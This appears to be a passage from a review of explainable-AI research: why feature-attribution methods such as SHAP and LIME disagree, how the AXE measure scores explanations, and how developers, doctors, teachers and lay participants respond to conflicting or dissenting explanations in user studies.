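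Some of the measured disagreement may not come from the models' reasons. The study counted predictions as the same if they gave the same yes-or-no answer, but SHAP normally divides up the score behind the answer. Two models that put a defendant's risk at 51 and 99 per cent both call him high-risk, but their attributions should differ. The study also used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so comparisons between the two families changed the explanation method as well as the model. The average rank correlation was 0.261 higher for pairs of tree-based models than for pairs of one tree-based model and logistic regression. When the study used LIME for every model, on five datasets, this gap shrank to 0.078. Thackshanaramana's explanation is that LIME fits a linear formula to every model and so makes them look more alike. The use of two versions of SHAP could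 also have contributed to the larger gap.

The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers most decisive compared XGBoost with logistic regression on identical training data, and XGBoost with another XGBoost that had a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.369 for the first comparison and exactly 1.000 for the second. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the new seed probably produced the same model again. If so, the perfect correlation is not evidence that different XGBoost models agree. In the main experiment, pairs of different tree-based models had average correlations between 0.59 and 0.73.

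In the preprint's worked example from COMPAS, XGBoost gives most weight to a defendant's prior convictions and then age, and logistic regression reverses the two. Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 for this case, but the weights printed in the paper give about 0.7.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations of all the models that make the same prediction for it. An institution could report an explanation with confidence if the score is above 0.7, and should send the case to a human reviewer if it is below 0.5. In a check that held out one model at a time, the held-out model's explanation agreed with the others 89.2 per cent of the time when the score was high and 34.1 per cent when it was low. These figures come from the same datasets used to set the thresholds.

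The score measures whether an explanation is typical of a group of models, not whether it is faithful to the one in use. If the deployed model is the only one that relies on sex, its explanation will get a low score because it is unusual, even if it is correct. A developer would most want to see that explanation. Thackshanaramana concedes that someone choosing between models might find the disagreement informative.

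Differences between the models' explanations are more informative about the models than about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which warns business researchers about this, took the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and found that explanations varied between models that predicted about equally well. A researcher who explains one accurate model to learn what makes customers leave may therefore learn only how that model predicts it. For a developer choosing between the models, the variation is a reason to examine them further.

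### Three principles for judging explanations

If explanations are to help with the choice of model, they must change when the model's reasons change. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, make this a condition for any measure of how good an explanation is. Their short workshop paper from January applies a longer one, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), to models with similar predictions. Both papers set out three principles:

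- Local contextualization: an explanation should depend on the case it explains, so a measure should not always favour the same explanation for every case.
- Model relativism: an explanation should depend on the model, so a measure should favour a different explanation when another model makes similar predictions by a different mechanism.
- On-manifold evaluation: a measure should consider only how the model behaves on realistic inputs (the "manifold" is the region where real data lie).

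The last principle targets methods such as LIME and SHAP, which run the model on artificial inputs, and measures that test explanations in the same way. Such a measure may favour explanation methods that create their artificial inputs as it does. In the 2025 paper, Rawal and colleagues show mathematically that one can use a measure of this type to derive an explanation method that gets the best possible score on it, and that LIME can be derived this way.

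Two linear models illustrate model relativism, one with feature weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Benchmarks commonly treat a linear model's weights as its correct explanation and score other explanations by how well they agree with those weights, using six measures defined by Krishna and colleagues. Suppose an explanation method returns (0.9, 0.1). This has the right order and signs for both models, so it gets a full score for both, even though the first feature matters more in the first model than in the second. It would also get a full score for models with weights of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98), although the first of these almost ignores its second feature and the other treats its two features nearly equally.

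A developer could plausibly have to choose between these two models. If both features follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, and each model approves applicants with a positive output, the models will disagree on only about 4 per cent of applicants. But the example shows a weakness of rankings more than of comparison with a correct answer. A measure based on the size of the weights could distinguish the models, because the first feature has 70 per cent of the total weight in one and 62.5 per cent in the other.

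The case for local contextualization depends on what the explanation is for. Rawal and colleagues object that comparing every explanation with the model's weights, which are the same for every applicant, rewards a single global explanation. This objection holds if the explanation should show what each feature contributed to a particular applicant's result. But if it should show how fast the output changes when a feature rises, the weights are the correct answer for everyone.

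### How AXE scores an explanation

Rawal and colleagues propose their own measure, AXE, which needs neither a correct explanation to compare with nor artificial inputs. It rests on the idea that the important features should be the ones that best predict the model's output. The procedure is:

1. Take one case and its explanation, and keep the n features with the largest numbers, ignoring their signs.
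2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to this one on those n features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Do the same for every other case, using the features that its own explanation ranks highest, and calculate how often the prediction is right.

As a formula, with v cases in the dataset,

AXE = (1/v) × Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = m(xᵢ)]

Here m(xᵢ) is the model's output for case i, ŷᵢ is the prediction from the neighbours, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The score compares the prediction with the model's output, not the true outcome, so a faithful explanation of a bad model can still score well. To avoid choosing n, the user can calculate the score for every possible n and combine the results.

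Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts yes whenever the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For the case at (2, 2), if an explanation ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts yes, and AXE is about 1. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where half the predictions are yes, and AXE is about 0.5.

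An older measure, which alters the supposedly important feature and records how much the model's output changes, has trouble with this simple case. Small changes to the first feature leave the case on the same side of zero, so the output stays the same and the measure cannot distinguish the two explanations. Larger changes can distinguish them but are more likely to produce inputs unlike any real data.

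Developers can use AXE to choose between conflicting explanations of a real prediction. The 2025 paper begins with four different explanations of one positive result from a neural network that predicts diabetes. With the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. For a single case, each score is presumably the share of the five neighbours that had the same result as the patient. SHAP would then lead integrated gradients by only one neighbour, which is weak evidence for preferring it.

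### Tests of AXE and their limits

The researchers who invented AXE ran all the tests of it in the two papers. The broadest test covered four datasets, two types of model and seven explanation methods, one of which produced random explanations. AXE gave broadly similar results with one, three, five or nine neighbours. Rawal and colleagues report that none of the eight older measures reliably separated the random explanations from the rest, and that the two based on altering the inputs ranked the random ones particularly high.

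The other main test concerned deception. A developer can build a discriminatory model so that common explanations hide the discrimination. A measure counted as detecting this if it scored an explanation naming the protected feature, such as race or sex, higher on average than a misleading one. AXE did so in all ten comparisons, while the two older measures based on altering the inputs did so in seven and three.

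These were favourable conditions for AXE. Each model based its decisions on one protected feature, so neighbours with the same value of that feature almost always gave the right answer. A lender's model might draw on race indirectly, through a dozen correlated features, and no single feature would stand out so clearly. Rawal and colleagues also wrote the competing explanations, including the correct one. AXE can only rank the explanations it is given, so an auditor who has only misleading ones may not realise that the highest-scoring explanation is misleading too.

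AXE uses only the dataset, the model's outputs and the explanations, so if two models have the same output for every case in the dataset, any set of explanations must get the same score for both. Suppose a bank scores applicants with either 3a + b or 8a and approves those above some threshold. If every applicant's b is five times their a, the two models give identical scores. Applicants with a similar a also have a similar b, so neighbours on either feature predict the decision equally well. AXE therefore gives an explanation that ranks b first the same score as one that ranks a first, even for the model 8a, which never uses b.

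Two of the principles conflict here. Model relativism requires different explanations for 3a + 5b and 8a because their mechanisms differ. On-manifold evaluation allows the measure to consider only realistic inputs, and on those the models are indistinguishable. SHAP faces the same choice. If it infers an absent feature from the other one, it gives (4, 4) for both models and hides the difference. If it replaces the absent feature with its average, it gives (3, 5) and (8, 0), but it relies on combinations of features that no one in the data has.

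The January paper correctly says that AXE can distinguish models in a Rashomon set that make different predictions, but it leaves out the case where the developer most needs help, which is when the models predict alike on her data. She cares about inputs outside the data because next year's applicants may include people whose b is not five times their a, and the two models will make different decisions about them.

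AXE would not solve the problem with the (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) models either. It uses the order of the features but not the relative sizes of their weights, so for either model the explanations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) must get the same score. It also ignores signs, so it would not help Krishna and colleagues' interviewee, who had two opposite accounts of a past bankruptcy, if both accounts gave bankruptcy the same rank.

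### Experiments in which people chose between models

None of this shows that developers make better choices when explanations differ. The closest evidence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two versions of their classifier for messages about Christianity and atheism, one trained on data from which they had removed many of the misleading words. The original was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out messages and the cleaned version on 88.6 per cent, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the original. But on new web pages about the same subjects, the original was right on 57.3 per cent and the cleaned version on 69.0 per cent.

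Participants saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, for six messages and with up to six words each. They were good at picking the version that did better on the new pages, and they did best with LIME and messages chosen to cover the most important words. The differences between the explanations helped them choose. But the participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion, a hundred in each condition, and anybody could see the fault in a list of words. A developer comparing two credit models may not find anything as obviously wrong as "Posting". The two classifiers also didn't predict alike, as their accuracy on the held-out messages differed by more than five percentage points.

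Ribeiro and colleagues also tested models that were harder to tell apart, but with a simulated user. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was within 0.1 per cent on validation data but differed by at least 5 per cent on test data. The better forest relied less on ten artificial features that were useful only during training and validation. The simulated user was a program that flagged any artificial feature in LIME's explanations as untrustworthy. It could identify the better forest this way, and did so more reliably with more cases. The program was given the list of artificial features in advance, whereas a developer has to work out which they are.

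People can also choose the better model using explanations that may not be faithful. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that untrained users could tell a stronger image classifier from a weaker one by their explanations, even when both made identical predictions. These explanations combined a heat map with guided backpropagation. Other researchers found that guided backpropagation produced similar pictures after they replaced a network's weights with random numbers. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that the heat maps do not reflect the model's computations either. The users' success shows that the pictures differed in a helpful way, but not that they correctly described what each network did.

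The explanation method also affects whether people notice a difference between models. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), 48 participants saw explanations from a strong model beside those from a weaker one and judged which would perform better. When the weaker model was far behind, they could tell with either plain gradients or integrated gradients. When it was closer, though still well behind, they were right 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients but only 52 per cent with integrated gradients, close to guessing. A developer who had used only integrated gradients might have concluded that the models worked in much the same way.

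Some experiments make the choice easier than it would be in practice. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people without AI expertise to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers made the same decisions on five images, so only their explanations differed, and the researchers had selected images for which the more accurate models gave more reasonable explanations. This task can test whether people understand an explanation, but a developer has no guarantee that her more accurate model will also give more reasonable explanations.

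Ribeiro and colleagues ran one experiment with people closer to developers, 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students examined a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of them trusted it before seeing its explanations, and three did afterwards. This supports the use of explanations, but the experiment used only one model and one explanation method, so it did not test the effect of disagreement between explanations.

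No experiment appears to have shown that differing explanations help developers choose better models, so people have argued for this benefit but not yet measured it. In a direct test, researchers would give developers pairs of equally accurate models, show the explanations to only some of the developers, and check on new data whether that group had picked the better model more often.

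## Doctors and teachers shown more than one explanation of a prediction

Doctors and teachers, unlike developers, can seldom experiment with a model when its explanations conflict. Two studies gave people in these professions several explanations at once. The doctors could check the explanations against the X-ray, while the teachers had very little to check them against.

### A heat map and a text about the same X-ray

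In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from Britain and Romania. All had learned to read chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The system was right 70 per cent of the time.

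Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The same image classifier made all the suggestions, though participants believed they were using four different systems. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, which colour the regions that supposedly most influenced the classifier's suggestion. A language model wrote the texts from the suggested finding and the classifier's internal representation of the image. It was trained on real radiology reports, so its texts described the evidence for a finding much as a radiologist would.

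Either explanation could be unfaithful. Critics argue that Grad-CAM's maps don't reflect a network's computations, and a language model that starts from the suggested finding can write a good case for it regardless of what the classifier relied on. Kayser and colleagues measured what they call explanation correctness instead of faithfulness. Three expert radiologists rated, from 1 to 7, how clinically correct the information in each explanation was. If the suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation identified signs that would be relevant to it, so a wrong suggestion could come with a highly rated explanation.

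Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones:

| Cases | Text alone compared with | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Heat map alone | −6.2 |
| Wrong suggestion | Heat map and text | −7.3 |
| Right suggestion, poorly rated explanation | Heat map alone | +6.6 |
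| Right suggestion, poorly rated explanation | Heat map and text | +5.7 |

Text alone produced more overreliance (the first two rows) than either condition with a heat map. It did the most harm when the explanation of a wrong suggestion was rated highly. Participants were then 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation.

The last two rows show that when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants given both a heat map and text showed more underreliance than those given text alone. Wrong suggestions made up 30 per cent of the cases, so an improvement of 7.3 points on those adds only about 2 points to overall accuracy. A loss of about 3 points on the right suggestions would cancel that gain, which is consistent with the lack of an overall difference.

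Showing both explanations helped most when a right suggestion had a highly rated explanation or a wrong one had a poorly rated explanation. In these cases, participants who saw both text and a heat map were more accurate than those who saw text alone (by 7.1 points), a heat map alone (4.5) or no explanation (6.3). After a correction for the number of tests, the combination still had a statistically significant benefit, but some of the study's other effects were no longer significant.

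A doctor can't choose to see only these cases without already knowing whether the suggestion was right. The researchers also selected the X-rays to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so a hospital with a different mix of good and bad explanations could see a different balance of benefit and harm.

The participants' opinions poorly reflected these effects. On average they ranked the system with text highest and the one with heat maps lowest, and they estimated that the heat-map system was 17 per cent less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate by design.

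### What happened when the heat map and the text conflicted

Kayser and colleagues did not separately analyse cases in which the two explanations disagreed, for example if a heat map highlighted the left lung while the text described a shadow in the right one. For the condition with both explanations, they used a single rating of how correct the pair was as a whole. A middling score could mean that both explanations were mediocre, or that one was good and the other bad.

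The radiologists also rated each heat map and each text separately, so a new analysis could at least pick out the pairs with very different scores. Even those pairs might not conflict, because a text that exaggerates the severity of pneumonia can accompany a heat map that highlights the right area.

It is therefore uncertain why the heat map reduced overreliance. Participants may have compared the two explanations and become suspicious when they didn't fit together, or they may have noticed that the highlighted area looked wrong on the X-ray. The second possibility is plausible because, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did nearly as well with the heat map alone as with both explanations. They also took 43.1 seconds per case with both and 42.8 with text alone, so there is little sign that they spent extra time comparing the two.

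Among participants who correctly rejected a suggestion, those who saw only a heat map rated it more useful the less correct it was, which suggests that a bad heat map helped them notice the error. This pattern did not appear among those who saw only text or both explanations. If conflict between the explanations had been the main warning sign, we might have expected a similar pattern among those who saw both.

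### Teachers choosing among three explanations

The teachers in the other study did see explanations that disagreed. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a separate neural network for each of nine university courses to predict which students would pass. The networks used 110 features of the students' online behaviour, such as how many quiz problems they attempted and how early they watched the videos. The researchers explained each network's predictions for 100 students with both LIME and SHAP.

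LIME and SHAP disagreed on the important features for all nine networks. In one pair of courses, early quiz viewing counted in a student's favour under LIME and against the student under SHAP. Some of the difference came from the settings, because LIME by default includes only ten features in each explanation, while SHAP spread small weights over many more. The choice of method affected the explanations more than the choice of course did.

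Swamy and colleagues then interviewed 26 university teachers of science and technology subjects, using the first five interviews to refine the questions. The other 21 teachers each considered two courses. For each course, they first named the features they thought best separated passing from failing students, then saw three charts of feature importance. The researchers described the charts as the output of three state-of-the-art methods. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. For the third, the researchers took another method's output and deliberately made it inaccurate by switching some features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The teachers did not know this, and the charts did not name the methods.

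The paper reports the teachers' choices as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the falsified explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, online and in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online only | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics (surveying and mapping), online only | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers chose the falsified explanation 12 times out of 42, compared with the 14 expected by chance. They noticed that the explanations differed, rating the agreement between explanations at 2.1 to 2.8 out of 5 on average, but this didn't help them find the false one.

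Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses, which Swamy and colleagues consider a notable inconsistency. This is weaker evidence than the choices of the falsified explanation, because the charts were in a different order for each course and teachers couldn't have stuck to one method deliberately. LIME may also describe one network better and SHAP another.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted whichever explanation fitted their existing beliefs. The data scientists who compared explanations of the COMPAS network often gave intuition as a reason too. But the features the teachers had named beforehand matched their chosen explanation in only 26.5 per cent of cases. The researchers don't report whether the rejected explanations matched even less often, which they would need to show to support their suggestion.

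### What the teachers would have changed

Eighteen of the 21 teachers suggested at least one way to improve a course. In the programming scenario, which involved adapting a course for online teaching, seven of the ten teachers would have changed the curriculum, for example by reordering the material. In the other scenario, five of the eleven would have spread the problems differently over the course, and four would have shortened the videos. Several thought the final quizzes became difficult too suddenly and proposed easier questions to prepare students for them.

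These ideas came from a summary that combined the methods' results, not from the three conflicting charts. The researchers showed the teachers this summary before asking for suggestions. It listed the two features whose importance rose most between the courses and the two whose importance fell most. The teachers rated these findings about 4 out of 5 for plausibility, and Swamy and colleagues conclude that the combined findings are more trustworthy than those of any single method.

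The ratings don't justify that conclusion, because the same teachers had also found a falsified explanation plausible. Combining the results hid the methods' disagreement from the teachers without establishing which method was right. The study also didn't test whether the suggestions would help students. An experienced teacher might propose shorter videos after seeing almost any list of features. A comparison group given an arbitrary list would have shown whether the model contributed anything to the suggestions.

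### Telling a better explanation from a worse one

People might still respond sensibly to a bad explanation even if they can't tell that it is bad. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested this with 136 people, 83 of them experts and 53 non-experts according to a preliminary test. For each of 12 photographs of birds, participants named the species, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their answer. Half the suggestions and half the explanations were wrong, and all four combinations appeared.

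Some participants got a text describing the bird's features, which the researchers counted as incorrect if it didn't fit the species the system suggested. Others got the three photographs that the system considered most similar, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one suggested. An explanation that is incorrect in this sense may still be faithful. In one case, the system mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who noticed this could have worked out the right answer from the "incorrect" explanation.

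Experts made use of such mismatches, but three matching photographs made a wrong suggestion more convincing. When experts had started with the right answer and the system suggested a wrong one, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs didn't fit the suggestion and 29 per cent if they did. Text had no comparable effect, perhaps because a wrong detail about a wing is easier to miss than a picture of a different bird.

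But non-experts who had started with a wrong answer were also 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the system's right one when the photographs didn't match it. This figure should be treated with caution, because another passage in the paper, which combines photographs and text, reports the opposite for non-experts. Non-experts' final accuracy was 49 per cent with correct photographs and 37 per cent with incorrect ones. In the regression covering all participants, however, the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on final accuracy.

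The participants in the bird study knew something about the subject. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which participants had no such knowledge to rely on. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes according to whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made this stretch hard to find, so participants depended on a heat map to locate it. For one group, the heat map covered the right stretch completely. For the other three, the researchers shifted it to overlap that stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

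After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants had to predict the system's answer for 20 new ones:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated in the text |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, most participants had learned almost nothing about the system, yet nearly two in five still said they understood it. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. People shown a misleading heat map could not rely on their own sense of understanding to recognise that it was misleading.

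Even a perfect heat map did not ensure that participants understood the system. With full overlap, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe what the system was detecting. Each participant saw only one level of correctness, so the experiment can't show whether people would recognise the better of two heat maps. It does suggest that asking people which one makes more sense would be an unreliable way to tell which is better.

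Professionals' ratings of explanation methods can help a designer decide how to present an explanation, but they don't show which of two conflicting explanations to believe. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts reviewed LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that detects design shortcuts likely to make software harder to change. They rated LIME higher for showing causes (4.10 against 3.10) and SHAP slightly higher for informativeness (3.50 against 3.30). In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical users found arguments based on feature attributions more plausible and easier to understand than those based on counterfactuals.

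### When a second explanation works as a check

The doctor had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia, while the teacher had to decide which explanation of a network to trust. The doctor could look at the area that the heat map highlighted and see whether anything was wrong there, without knowing which explanation was more faithful to the classifier. The teacher knew from experience what makes students pass, but a network may have learned something else, and she had no way to find out, so a second explanation left her with a choice she had no basis for making.

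A teacher with a different decision to make could use the same explanations as a check. Suppose the network predicts that a student will fail, and one method attributes the prediction to missed videos while the other attributes it to late quizzes. She can talk to the student and look at his work. She still won't know which method described the network correctly, but she may learn whether he needs help.

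A professional could also treat disagreement between explanations as a warning. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recommend this to analysts because, they say, methods may conflict where a model has little data or behaves erratically, and such cases deserve a closer look before anyone acts on the prediction. This works only if conflicts are more common when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a system is wrong on 30 of 100 X-rays, and its two explanations conflict on 20 of those 30 but on only 14 of the other 70. The system is then wrong on 59 per cent of the X-rays with conflicting explanations, compared with 30 per cent overall, and a doctor who looks again at those 34 X-rays could catch up to two thirds of the mistakes.

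If the explanations conflict on half of the wrong suggestions and half of the right ones, the chance of an error stays at 30 per cent when they conflict, and the doctor rechecks 50 X-rays that are no more likely than the rest to have a wrong suggestion. With LIME and SHAP, which disagreed about every network on the course data, such a warning might appear almost all the time. A hospital would have to measure how often its explanations conflict on right and on wrong suggestions before telling doctors to treat a conflict as a warning.

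## Readers of hotel reviews given an opposing explanation

The doctors and teachers compared explanations of a single prediction. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested what happens when people also see an explanation of the opposite prediction. The paper treats explanations as arguments and compares the user to a judge, who should hear both sides before deciding. A dissenting explanation explains the prediction of a second model, g, that disagrees with the first model, f, so a case x can have one only when f(x) ≠ g(x). Two conflicting attributions of one loan refusal don't meet this definition, because both explain a refusal.

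### Twenty reviews and four displays

The experiment used a public collection of 1,600 short reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and half were fakes written by crowd workers who had seen only a hotel's name and website. In an earlier study, people could tell the two apart at most 62 per cent of the time. The reference model, a linear classifier that weighs the words in a review, was right about 87 per cent of the time, and a second model, a small neural network, was right 79 per cent of the time.

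Reingold and colleagues chose 20 reviews on which the two models made opposite predictions. The reference model was right on 12 and wrong on 8. Since every review is either real or fake, the second model was right on exactly those 8. The researchers recruited participants online, and 178 passed the attention checks, about 45 for each of four displays:

- Prediction only: the reference model's prediction, without an explanation.
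- One explanation: the same prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted.
- Dissenting explanation: the same prediction and explanation, then a line saying that another model predicted the opposite, with the words that supported the second prediction highlighted.
- Mixed evidence: the reference model's prediction, with its evidence for "real" in orange and its evidence for "deceptive" in blue.

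LIME chose the words from the 15 that most influenced each model. All participants got tips for spotting fake reviews and a warning that the AI was sometimes wrong.

### Less agreement and less trust

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the 8 wrong predictions that a participant agreed with. Overreliance was lower with the dissenting explanation than with a single explanation (p < 0.001) or with mixed evidence (p = 0.009). Accuracy over all 20 reviews did not differ significantly between the displays. The researchers had expected participants to agree with wrong predictions more often when they saw a single explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but they report no such increase.

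Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI's suggestions on a five-point scale. Stated trust was lowest in the group that saw dissenting explanations, and many in that group commented that they distrusted the suggestions. A few said they had followed whichever prediction came with more highlighted words, though the number of highlighted words is at best a rough sign of each model's confidence in its prediction.

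In an appendix that the 2024 conference version leaves out, the researchers describe a further 45 people who judged the same reviews without any AI. These people were right 61 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from any of the four groups. The researchers also compared their answers with the predictions they had not seen, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

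κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.115 for people without AI and 0.34 for those who saw one explanation. People who saw a dissenting explanation had a kappa similar to that of the group without AI, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. The dissent seems to have cancelled most of the AI's influence. This comparison is less secure than the others because the researchers recruited the group without AI after the main experiment.

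### What unchanged accuracy implies

Reingold and colleagues argue that if the dissent had only caused underreliance, accuracy would have dropped. This is correct, but if accuracy stayed the same while overreliance fell, underreliance must have risen. Suppose that agreement with the 8 wrong predictions falls by a fraction d, and agreement with the 12 right ones by a fraction u. On average, each participant gains 8d right answers and loses 12u, so accuracy changes by

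(8d − 12u) / 20

This is zero only if u is two thirds of d. The participant then loses 12 × ⅔d = 8d right answers, as many as she gains.

The kappa figures give a rough idea of the size of this exchange. If the reference model classified half the reviews as real, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and the two kappas correspond to participants agreeing with the model on about 13.4 and 11.2 of the 20 reviews. Since accuracy did not change, half of this drop was on reviews the model got wrong and half on reviews it got right. The average participant who saw an opposing explanation therefore avoided about one more of the model's mistakes and rejected about one more of its correct predictions.

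A non-significant difference also doesn't show that accuracy was equal. With about 45 people per group and 20 reviews each, chance alone could shift the difference between two groups by roughly 4 or 5 percentage points either way. If the dissent reduced agreement equally for right and wrong predictions, the same overall drop in agreement would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Reingold and colleagues suggest that dissenting explanations may help people calibrate their trust, but their results are also compatible with general distrust.

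### Dissent on other reviews

On the 20 chosen reviews, the reference model was right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than people without AI. The researchers had looked for a task on which AI does better than people, but they acknowledge that with these reviews the AI could give little help. Low trust in the model was appropriate for these reviews but would be a mistake across the whole collection. The opposing explanation also appeared beside every prediction, so its presence didn't help readers tell which predictions were wrong.

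In ordinary use, a second model would disagree with the reference model only sometimes. The two models disagreed on 32 test reviews, 10 per cent of the total. The reference model was more accurate, so it was probably right on most of these. If its only mistakes among the 32 were the 8 used in the experiment, the same change in behaviour would gain 8d right answers on those reviews and lose 24 × ⅔d = 16d on the other 24. Disagreement that did not reduce accuracy in the experiment could therefore reduce it in ordinary use.

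Reingold and colleagues also tried to produce dissent more often. One way is to train the second model both to fit the true labels y and to contradict the reference model:

loss = (1/n) Σ l(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ l(g(xᵢ), 1 − f(xᵢ))

Here l is the penalty for a prediction that misses its target, and λ sets the importance of contradicting f. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of test reviews on which the two models disagreed from 8.7 to 16.6 per cent, while the second model's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 80.7 per cent. Another method gives extra weight to the training examples that the reference model gets wrong. With the largest weight tested, the second model corrected 40 per cent of the reference model's mistakes, compared with 28 per cent without extra weight.

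The researchers could also produce a model that disagreed about a particular review by training it on that review with the opposite label. When they added the relabelled review to 320 training reviews, the new model made the opposite prediction for that review 91 per cent of the time and was still 84 per cent accurate overall. But if a developer can produce a disagreeing model for almost any prediction, right or wrong, the disagreement is not evidence that the prediction is mistaken.

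Such a dissent may not contain much new information either. Some of a neural network's predictions changed after fewer than five more training steps on the relabelled review. In those cases, the lists of most important words before and after the change overlapped by about 95 per cent. The words supporting the new prediction were therefore probably much the same as those that had weighed against the original one. The participants did not see dissents of this kind, because theirs came from a separately trained network.

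### Conflict within one system

The opposing explanation in the experiment came from a second model with the opposite prediction, so the result does not show that conflicting explanations of one model help. It also doesn't show that the second explanation mattered, because readers also saw a statement that another model disagreed. No group saw that statement without the highlighted words, so the statement alone might have had the same effect.

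The mixed-evidence display is the closer test, because both sets of words came from the same model. Participants who saw it agreed with more of the wrong predictions than those who saw the dissent. Reingold and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between mixed evidence and a single explanation, so it is unclear whether the evidence against the prediction helped. Even this display did not show disagreement between methods, since a single run of LIME produced both colours and no word counted both for and against the prediction.

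In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied conflict between the parts of one AI system. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each listing once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined assessment as the AI's advice, and half also saw the two partial assessments. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, both when the partial assessments agreed and when they disagreed.

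| Partial assessments | Participant's response | Only the advice shown | Partial assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing explanations disagree had almost no effect on people, but seeing them agree made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The advice was no more likely to be right when the explanations agreed. Accuracy on these listings still rose by 3.8 percentage points, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. The hotel experiment had the reverse trade-off, with people following both right and wrong advice less often.

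Half the participants in each group also got written explanations. These improved accuracy slightly, but adding them did not significantly increase the effect of showing the partial assessments. Each partial explanation covered only the photographs or only the specifications, so participants had to work out why the two assessments differed. Mishra and colleagues also point out that the display included no instruction to treat disagreement as a warning. Such an instruction would have been misleading in this experiment, because the advice was wrong equally often whether the partial assessments agreed or disagreed.

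The car experiment is also a limited test of conflicting explanations, because its two partial assessments used different information about the car and so were separate predictions rather than two explanations of the same prediction. It does show that people can see a conflict within one system and behave as if it were not there.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The mixed-evidence display and the car experiment both gave people the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes leaving the answer out. He compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But he argues that most AI decision aids resemble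 Bluster, because they recommend one option and explain only why it is best.

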